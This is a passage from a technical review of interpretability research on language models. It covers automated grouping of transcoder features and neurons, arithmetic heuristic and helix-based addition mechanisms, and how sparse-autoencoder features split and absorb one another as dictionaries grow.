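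The smaller changes provide some evidence about the labels. Zeroing the group for even sums raised the odd numbers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, while both stay close to zero after most other removals. This kind of error is expected if the label is right. But zeroing "sums near 42" left 42 at 93.8%, no lower than after removing most unrelated groups. The main alternative to 42 was usually 18, the first number in the problem, so the test measured in large part whether the model repeats a number from the prompt, not how it adds.

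One explanation is that the answer depends on many partial rules, as Nikankin and colleagues found, so no single group should be decisive. The other is that the program split up neurons that act together. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a fairly small set can be decisive for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed the contributions of transcoder features that match 28 neurons already linked to addition, all in one layer, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. That figure covers many problems and ADAG's covers only one, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the result makes the second explanation more plausible, and testing ADAG's groups in combination would help decide between the two explanations.

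### Sorting features with a language model

Patel and colleagues asked what the simplest useful automation would be. They worked with transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. For each feature in a pruned graph, GPT-5 mini reads five passages that activate it, along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and writes a description such as "Dallas (city)" or "say capital city". The same model then groups the descriptions in three phases:

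1. It reads the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups, leaving out features that seem irrelevant.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing group, to no group or, rarely, to a new one.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

At every phase, the model also receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. Annotating a graph of about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents, and annotating one of about 585 nodes costs around 60 cents.

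The instructions include several of the judgments that human annotators make. Features that promote a word, features that represent it and features that suppress it must go in separate groups. How finely to divide a topic depends on the prompt. In the Dallas graph, features for neighbouring southern states might share a group while those for Texas have their own. Features for grammar and punctuation usually stay ungrouped.

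The graph determines only which features survive pruning and which of them come first in the model's input. The input doesn't include the features' layers, their token positions or the edges between them. Two features with similar descriptions can therefore end up in one group even if they feed different parts of the network.

### Comparison with hand-made groups

To evaluate the groups, Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. They wrote a description of every group, whether made by hand or automatically, and gave a language model two tests. In the feature test, the model has to pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In the text test, it has to pick which five of ten passages activate features in the group.

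| Grouping | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human ones. The text test results suggest that the two are about equally interpretable. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher, at 72.0% against 70.9%. The pipeline's large lead on the feature test is harder to interpret, because the pipeline sorted the features by the same descriptions that the judge reads. Human annotators also consider how features connect, so they may have good reasons to group features whose descriptions differ.

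The wrong options in both tests come from features that belong to no group. This probably lowers the human scores further, because people grouped about 34 features per graph and left hundreds out, including some that would have fitted their groups and now serve as wrong options. It also means the tests don't measure whether the groups are distinct from one another. If a program merged all its Texas and California features into a group called "US states", a judge could still easily tell that group's features from leftover features for punctuation.

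### The missing step in capital questions

A better test is whether the pipeline finds a step that researchers have reason to expect. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. In 97 of the graphs, the pipeline produced a group for the right state or country. A manual check of the other three showed that the pipeline had missed suitable features in two and the third had none left after pruning.

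Steering gives better evidence that the model uses that step, since the group's name alone wouldn't show it. Zeroing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it, on questions the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong.

The score of 97 may somewhat overstate how well the method works, though. The language model's instructions are to keep groups for neighbouring states and to dissolve groups such as "containment verb", and both examples closely fit questions about "the state containing Dallas". On a less familiar kind of prompt, the model would have less guidance about which groups to expect.

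Patel and colleagues also tried the pipeline on prompts where they didn't know what to look for. They annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model rate them, and reviewed the top ten by hand. Two seemed interesting. In one, the model completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained groups for rivers and streams, although the text didn't mention water. When the team let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been representing a river before it named one. At this scale, automatic grouping is useful for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested with experiments.

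### Coherent groups without a mechanism

Addition problems show a limit of both the pipeline and its scores. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 of them, producing 1,885 groups, and had a language model classify the groups' names. About 65% of the names referred to something on the surface of the text, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% referred to outputting a number. Only 12 names, fewer than 1%, referred to anything that could count as an arithmetic mechanism, although earlier work had found such mechanisms in language models.

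Yet these groups did well on the coherence tests. On a sample of 20 addition graphs, the judge scored 87% on the feature test, above the human groups' 66.6% on the other prompts, and 70% on the text test. A group called "year digits" can be perfectly coherent because all its features respond to digits in years, but still not explain how the model gets from 114+405 to 519.

The likely cause is the evidence that the language model receives. The passages that activate a number feature most strongly are often about dates or prices, because most numbers in ordinary text are. A feature that is active for sums of a certain size might therefore be described as a feature for years, and the language model can't recover the distinction from that description. ADAG found "sums near 42" because it compared neurons on thousands of addition problems, where that pattern is visible. The two studies also used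 different models and units, but the difference in evidence probably matters most.

Similar evidence exists for single features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature and predicted from the description where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, even though the random version can't predict text. The gap was wider in small models.

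However, features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained model became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe and scores well, but the pattern it detects was already in the input. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same measurements on a random model as a baseline. Likewise, a group's high coherence score is a reason to trust its label as a description of what the members respond to, but separate evidence is needed to show that the group is a step in the model's computation.

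### Neurons or transcoder features

The two programs also start from different units. ADAG groups neurons, which avoids training a dictionary and leaves no reconstruction errors. Until recently, most researchers assumed that using neurons would require far more units than using SAE features. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They kept a small set of neurons or SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

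Two changes to the usual method closed most of the gap in circuit size between neurons and features. Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which mix the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second change was to replace the standard estimate of each neuron's influence with the frozen-network method that ADAG also uses, which made the circuits about as compact as those from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The task is a simple grammatical choice, so the result may not extend to everything a model does.

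Neurons seem harder to group by meaning than transcoder features. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on both for the 100 capital questions, and it grouped 21.6% of the MLP neurons and 60.2% of the transcoder features. They suggest that many neurons have no clear concept. But the percentages exaggerate the difference, because the neuron graphs included more of the less influential units, which are less likely to fit any group. The neuron graphs had about 148 nodes and the transcoder graphs about 45. The team included more neurons so that the pipeline would group similar numbers of each, and it grouped 32 neurons and 27 features per graph.

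Some of the losses were important, however. For a question about Burlington, the neuron version lacked the transcoder version's group for Vermont, the step that leads to the answer "Montpelier".

A likely explanation from Shabalin and Piotrowski is that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but their meaning is more mixed at lower ones. A description based on the passages that activate a neuron most may therefore be wrong when the neuron is only moderately active on the prompt. A transcoder feature that matches a neuron is typically active only about a third as often, so it may leave out many of the cases where the neuron means something else.

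One example is a prompt that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red". In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the prompt activates three neurons with mixed meanings and none specifically for red. The transcoder has features that each combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. A program that sorts neurons by description might leave out all three neurons, because none of their labels would consistently mention the colour. ADAG could still group these neurons if they respond to the same word and promote the same answer on the prompts it analyses, even if they behave differently on other prompts.

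A group of transcoder features that don't match single neurons can have a clear meaning and still be a poor guide to how the layer computes its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output change in response to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 means the two outputs change in exactly the same direction, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that match single neurons scored as well by themselves, while all the others together scored only about 0.05. In the last third of the layers, the features that match neurons make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for nearly every transcoder they tested, so the two programs often group much the same parts there.

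## Sorting arithmetic neurons into types defined in advance

A researcher can also define the groups first and then check which neurons fit them. Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic in October 2024, mainly in Llama3-8B, with types such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" and "the first operand is even". Each type is an explicit rule about numbers, so a program can list the prompts on which a neuron of that type should be active. This makes the labels easier to check than ones like "Texas" or "say a capital". Work on closely related models in 2025 and 2026 has suggested a different explanation for many of the same patterns.

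### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues began by testing whole components. They ran the model on a prompt such as "226−68=", replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on another prompt, such as "21+17=", and measured how far the probabilities moved from the first answer towards the second. Only a few attention heads mattered, and three of them copy the first operand, the operator and the second operand to the "=" token. There, MLPs in the second half of the model raise the logit of the answer.

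To check that these components were enough, they set everything else to its average value. They divided the logit of the right answer by the largest logit, a ratio called NL, and calculated

faithfulness = (NL of the circuit − NL with everything averaged) / (NL of the full model − NL with everything averaged)

The logit ratio averaged 0.96 over the four arithmetic operations, but it doesn't measure accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model answers wrongly. The circuit also contained entire MLP layers, so the 0.96 isn't evidence about individual neurons.

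They then repeated the replacements one neuron at a time and found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. The operations share many of these neurons, but roughly 45% of each set is unique to its operation, so they classified the neurons separately for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

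### Matching a neuron to a type

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation at the "=" token for every pair of operands from 0 to 300. Many plots had a clear shape, such as a diagonal band for a range of sums or regular stripes for operands with the same last digit. They turned these shapes into rules. Most rules require an operand or the result to lie in a range, leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or match a digit pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. Other rules cover equal operands and, in division, small sets of unrelated results.

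A neuron can be active on the right prompts without promoting the correct answer. For types that concern the result, the program therefore multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit its output vector gives the correct answer. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 3 on 3+6 and its output vector gives "9" a logit of 0.1, its score on that prompt is 0.3. If its activation on 4+6 is only 2 but the vector gives "10" a logit of 0.5, its score is 1.0, so 4+6 ranks higher. For types that concern a single operand, the program uses the activation alone, because these neurons often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

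The program then compares two lists. If k prompts fit the type, it takes the neuron's k highest-scoring prompts and computes

overlap = (number of prompts on both lists) / k

The neuron gets the label if the overlap is at least 0.6.

In an invented example, a neuron has a score for each of the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers. Its score is highest when the sum is 10 and falls off on both sides. The type "sum between 8 and 10" covers 28 problems. The neuron's 28 highest-scoring problems are all 27 with a sum of 9, 10 or 11, plus one with a sum of 8. Twenty of these fit the type, so the overlap is 20/28, or 0.71, and the neuron gets that label. It also gets the label "sum between 9 and 11", where its overlap is 1. Fifty problems have an even sum, but only 25 of the neuron's top 50 do, so it doesn't get the label "even sum".

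Real neurons often have several labels too. One neuron in Llama's last layer is classified as "result between 240 and 270", "result between 250 and 300" and "tens digit of the result is 5". Because the types overlap, removing all the neurons of one type also removes members of many others.

### How many matches to expect by chance

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type. The significance of this result depends on how easily a neuron can match a type by chance. If a neuron's activation is unrelated to a type, the expected overlap is the share of prompts that the type covers. This is about 0.5 for "the first operand is even", 0.07 for a particular remainder after division by 15, and 0.01 for a particular pair of final digits. A threshold of 0.6 is therefore only slightly above chance for an even first operand but about 60 times chance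 for a pair of final digits.

Random noise would still almost never pass, because across the 90,601 addition problems with operands from 0 to 300, an unrelated neuron's overlap would stay within about one percentage point of its expected value.

Neurons with a regular pattern that follows a different rule are a bigger concern. For example, a hypothetical neuron might respond only to how small the sum is. The type "first operand between 0 and 100" covers 30,401 addition problems. About 19,800 of the neuron's 30,401 highest-scoring problems have a first operand in that range, so the overlap is 0.65 and the neuron gets the label. By symmetry, it also gets the matching label for the second operand. Both labels would be misleading, because the neuron responds the same way to 20+130 and 130+20.

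Having many types also makes a match more likely. The remainder types alone include 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, and the program can try each on the first operand, the second operand and the result. Nikankin and colleagues wrote the list after looking at the plots, left out divisors that matched no neuron, and set the threshold by manually judging how many neurons it misclassified. The 91% therefore mostly measures how well the list describes the neurons it was based on. A useful baseline would be the share of neurons with no effect on arithmetic that also match a type.

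They concede part of this, and suggest looking for a method that finds a model's abstractions without human bias. They couldn't identify the patterns of the remaining 9% of neurons, and they leave open whether these neurons follow rules that people don't recognise.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) later applied the same types in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, giving three Llama 3 models the same problems as equations, Python code and word problems. In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were important for addition in all three formats, and 594 of them (76%) matched at least one type. They counted 2,304 matches among these 784 neurons in the equation format, which would be about four for each neuron that matched a type.

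Naganna and colleagues pooled the types into broad families, such as "remainder of the result", and checked whether each neuron belonged to the same families in every format. For addition, 54% of the neurons had exactly the same set of families in every format, compared with 5% for shuffled labels. The average over the four operations was 31%. This is good evidence that the labels reflect something stable in the neurons. A more lenient measure, which divides the number of families two formats share by the number that appear in either, is less informative. It was 0.76 for multiplication, but shuffled labels gave 0.57 because so many neurons have the same common families. Pooling also hides disagreement, since a neuron that tracks remainders after division by 5 in one format and by 7 in another would count as consistent.

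### Removing a type, and removing a prompt's types

Labels that describe activations well may still have little to do with how the model gets its answer. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the type and by less on prompts that didn't. But some difference was likely, because the program had chosen these neurons for being active on, or contributing to, the prompts that fit. A stronger control would remove equally active neurons with other labels.

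In a second experiment, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt. For "226−68=", the applicable types include "first operand even" and "result between 150 and 180". In all four models, removing the neurons that best matched the applicable types lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from types that don't apply. Removing one type at a time had a much smaller effect, which supports the claim that many types contribute to each answer. The result doesn't establish that the types are the right way to choose neurons. If removing the neurons that contribute most to the right answer had the same effect, the labels would add nothing to the prediction.

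If an answer depends on how many rules support it, prompts that the model gets wrong should have fewer matching neurons. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly, and found slightly more matching neurons on the incorrect ones. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit did differ in the expected direction, and was a little lower on the incorrect prompts. A list of the types that apply to a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will solve it, because yes-or-no labels omit the strength of each neuron's contribution, which matters more.

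The researchers also followed the types through the training of an older model, Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. Neurons acquired their final types gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their type to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the typed neurons contributed. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of an earlier mechanism that the types later replaced. But Pythia is poor at arithmetic. With operands up to 300, it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B. The experiment used only problems that Pythia had solved, and a model that learns to add reliably might develop differently.

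### The graph for 36+59

Ameisen and colleagues found similar types among transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, without defining the types in advance. They plotted each feature's activation for all 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99. Each plot shows every problem in that range on which the feature is active.

For 36+59, the graph divides into several parallel paths. One path carries the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a "6 plus 9" feature, which feeds features for sums that end in 5. Other paths carry the approximate size of the numbers. Features for "about 30" and "about 59" feed one for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". A sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 favour 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

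The researchers call "6 plus 9" a lookup-table feature because it works like one cell of an addition table. The model needs such a step because of how the features compute. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. If information about the two operands arrives separately, the total for a+b has the form h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), and therefore

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

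since both sides equal u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4). A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1+4 and 2+3. At least one of the totals on the right must then also pass the threshold, so the feature is active on 1+3 or 2+4 as well, where the sum is 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It prevents a feature from detecting an exact sum in one step. A feature for "6 plus 9" gets around it by covering only one combination of last digits, and a later feature can collect 6+9, 7+8 and the others into "ends in 5".

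Ameisen and colleagues attribute the constraint to the model's own neurons as well as to the transcoder. It doesn't hold for every network, though. A neuron in Llama 3 computes two separate sums of its inputs and multiplies them, after passing the first through a function that reduces negative values to nearly zero. With invented numbers that obey the same equation in each row of sums, such a neuron can pick out the right pair of problems:

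| | 1+4 | 2+3 | 1+3 | 2+4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sum | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Second sum | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Activation | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −2.9 |

The activation is positive only where the answer is 5. The graph from a transcoder trained on Llama could contain a lookup step that the neurons don't need.

Experiments on Haiku provide good evidence for the separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "ends in 6" group, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The whole last-digit path became weaker, while the "near 92" features barely changed. Reversing the groups for approximate size had the opposite effect and did not change the last-digit path. Reversing the "6 plus 9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. The exact rule that combines the paths is less certain, because reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the expected 92.

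These features are also active outside arithmetic problems. The "6 plus 9" feature, for example, is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. A volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, so the last digit of the year comes from adding 9 and 6. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changes the predicted year to 1998. A type defined on a grid of operands would describe this feature correctly but would not show how widely the model uses it.

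### Numbers as positions on clock faces

Other researchers studied how a model represents numbers and found more regular structure. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that a version of GPT-2 trained further on addition relies on Fourier features, which are waves that repeat at fixed intervals along the number line. Nikankin and colleagues accepted this finding but considered it only part of the mechanism, because many neurons implement other rules that build on such features.

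Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a complete method for addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They describe the representation of a number a as a combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair is a position on a clock face that returns to its start after T steps, and the extra straight-line component stretches the circles into a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on every clock. For 36+59, the ten-step clock has 36 degrees per step. The last digits 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the hundred-step clock, 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. A slightly blurred reading of the hundred-step clock shows only that the answer is near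 95, and the ten-step clock gives the exact last digit. This resembles the two kinds of path in Haiku.

To test the helix representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first operand, a, in addition problems and then replaced the model's activation with the helix for the original a. In GPT-J, this raised the original answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for restoring the true activation and 3.1 for using a polynomial fit in a. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no such effect. At the "=" token, a nine-parameter helix for a+b fits the activations in some layers better than a general-purpose description with 27 dimensions.

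Ameisen and colleagues found important features in Haiku that the helix's waves can't describe, namely features for sums that start with 9 or with 95. They also point out that their less important periodic features may be side effects of how the model represents numbers, and not steps in its computation.

### Types as parts of a single algorithm

A neuron that is active whenever the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 could act as an independent rule, or as one of several neurons that together set the position on the five-step clock. Plotting one neuron at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, so a researcher has to look at what the neurons do in combination.

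In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) sorted arithmetic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B into types defined in advance. They first located a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the sum, by training it so that swapping its contents between two prompts would swap the answers. Then they looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors align strongly with this subspace, scoring above 0.4 on a scale where 1 means the vector lies entirely within it. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Zeroing these 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%, with most of the drop on problems with two large operands.

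The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster writes to the clock with its own period, and the output vectors of different clusters are at right angles to one another. Each neuron contributes an arrow on its cluster's clock face, and its activation sets the arrow's length. On a problem equivalent to 18+4, the arrows in each cluster add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on that clock, though the individual arrows generally point elsewhere.

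The types from 2024 would divide these clusters. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and they write in opposite directions. Under the 2024 types, "odd result" and "even result" are separate heuristics, but the clustering of Feucht and colleagues groups the two neurons as one mechanism. Zeroing both shifts probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the wrong parity. So for these neurons, the 2024 labels describe real patterns but wrongly split one mechanism into two.

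The model also uses these neurons for problems that are not written as sums. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6+8=14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the residual stream from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, and the model usually output the corresponding sum, or sometimes that sum plus 100. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, 63% of these transfers still produced the right sum. There would be little reason to expect this if the model added using a set of unrelated rules for number patterns.

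To control answers by moving the clock positions directly, Feucht and colleagues had to make the change ten times its natural size, so later layers may use more than the clocks. The choice of the 28 neurons also depends on the method. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by a quick estimate of their effect on the answer. Its top 40 for addition included only 17 of the 28, but for questions about weekdays it recovered 14 of 15.

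Most of the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified are also in other layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on GPT-J suggests a likely explanation for many of them. They found that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 convert it to an answer. The Llama neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, after the layer where Feucht and colleagues found the addition, so it may be responding to a result that the model has already computed. If so, it implements a rule for choosing an output token, not a partial method of subtraction. This still needs a direct test, because the two studies used slightly different Llama models and Feucht and colleagues didn't study subtraction.

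Another proposal, *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), groups neurons in Llama 3 8B by whether their activations depend on the units, tens or hundreds digits of a problem. The researchers ran the model on 347+231, which is 578, and replaced the units neurons' activations with those from 261+512, which is 773. The predicted answer was 573, because only the last digit should change. Across 200 such pairs, the model switched to the predicted answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The groups cover around 60% of the neurons in a layer, so they can't be a compact list of parts like the 28 neurons.

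Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic types are fragments of these digit groups. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. This is compatible with the clocks, since those with 2, 5 and 10 steps depend only on the last digit. But the digit groups don't account for carrying. When the new units digits should have carried a 1 into the tens, the model mostly changed the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged, so some other part of the network must handle the carry.

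The case for a single algorithm is strongest for addition. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried the helix on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, it preserved less of the model's performance than a general-purpose description of the same size. The types from 2024 cover all four operations, and they may remain the more useful description for multiplication and division, even if some later turn out to be parts of a mechanism that nobody has yet identified.

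## How features split as the dictionary grows

Researchers who group dictionary features influence the result before they merge anything, by choosing the dictionary's size. Some grouping undoes splits that would not have occurred in a smaller dictionary.

### One feature becomes several

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" for the division of a broad feature into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. They compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features for the same one-layer model. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. Of the middle dictionary's three features, one responded mainly to letters and one mainly to digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and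 found ordinary text.

The letter and digit features predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives other digits much lower scores. This is probably because the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token. Features from other splits also differ in their predictions. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning texts promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

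Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, dictionary size would matter little.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports the same effect in Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest, so dictionary size affects which concepts appear as well as how finely they divide.

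Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it occurs in the training text. A concept has a 50% chance of getting one when its frequency is roughly one over the number of working features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working features for that chance.

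Researchers have no standard dictionary size. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that the three Sonnet dictionaries have between 83 and 2,833 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, while its author's team uses a ratio of about 2.

### New features and finer versions of old ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separate the two effects of size with a method they call stitching. They took eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the added feature duplicates it.

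Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity between decoder vectors serves as a shortcut. A feature in the larger dictionary counts as new if its closest match in the smaller one scores below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its closest matches score about 0.3. On inputs where this feature is active, the smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher.

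The remaining features are finer versions of old ones and have to replace them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features whose similarity exceeded the threshold and swapped each connected set together. They alternated additions and swaps to grow the dictionary in stages from 768 features to 12,288, and both lowered the error on average. Additions increased the number of features active on each input, while swaps usually reduced it, so the finer versions seem to express much the same information with fewer active features.

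Some replacement features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, which splitting alone would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active features. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active feature. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-feature dictionary, even though colour and shape vary separately.

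### Taking features apart

If large dictionaries contain features that are combinations of simpler ones, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to reconstruct each vector. It decomposed the feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

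The parts resemble features in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. Replacing each part's vector with its closest match from such a dictionary and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts also identified the feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a set of features that is unique, complete and indivisible. The evidence against completeness is strong, because the "make sure" test measures missing information directly. The evidence that features are divisible is weaker. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the multiple-choice test used random features as wrong answers, so a rough match of topic could often rule them out. One part of the feature for the Android operating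 system is "Californian cities", which looks more like an association in the training text than a component of the concept. The researchers also chose the meta-SAE's size, and a larger one might divide its parts again.

Still, the results cast doubt on whether larger dictionaries will eventually reach the smallest units. Enlarging the dictionary produces narrower features, but these may be further from the parts the model combines. For example, "blue square" is active on fewer inputs than "blue", but it is a less basic feature.

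### Absorption

The split features in these examples cover the same inputs as the broad feature they replace. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a less visible kind of split, in which a broad feature remains but stops firing on some of its cases. They had Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the letter from the model's activations. Then they looked for the dictionary feature closest to each letter's probe.

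In one dictionary for layer 3, a feature appeared to detect words starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", which the probe correctly classified as starting with S. A feature for variants of "short" was active instead. Its vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the S feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

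Ablating the "short" feature damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the S direction from the feature's vector, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues contrast absorption with an ordinary split in another dictionary, where one feature detects an uppercase L and another detects a lowercase one. A researcher can easily find and merge those two. Absorption is harder to notice because the passages that activate the S feature most strongly all fit its label.

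Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, across three families of language models, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main features don't activate at all and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **c** the direction for what is specific to "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, so the model's activation on "short" is **p** + **c**. Training penalises the sum of the feature activations, and it usually fixes decoder vectors at length 1 because longer vectors would allow smaller activations, and so a smaller penalty, for the same output.

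On the word "short", separate features for **p** and **c** each have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2. A combined feature has the vector (**p** + **c**)/√2 and needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both options rebuild the model's activation perfectly. On other words starting with S, only the parent feature is active and the penalty is 1 in either case. The combined feature therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.59 on every occurrence of "short" without raising it elsewhere.

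The change can also happen gradually. If the child feature takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, the penalty on "short" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty is 2 when δ is 0, 1.90 when it is 0.1, 1.62 when it is 0.5, and 1.41 when it is 1. It falls from the first small step, so training never has to raise the penalty before lowering it. The published proof by Chanin and colleagues lets the child's vector grow longer without adding to the penalty, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1, but the conclusion is the same.

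The argument depends on the child never occurring without its parent. If **c** could appear alone, the combined feature would add an unwanted amount of **p**, and the parent feature couldn't subtract it because activations can't be negative. A weaker effect remains when the child occasionally occurs alone. In a small artificial example, Chanin and colleagues let this happen 5% of the time, and the parent feature's activation was 0.67 instead of 1 when parent and child were both present.

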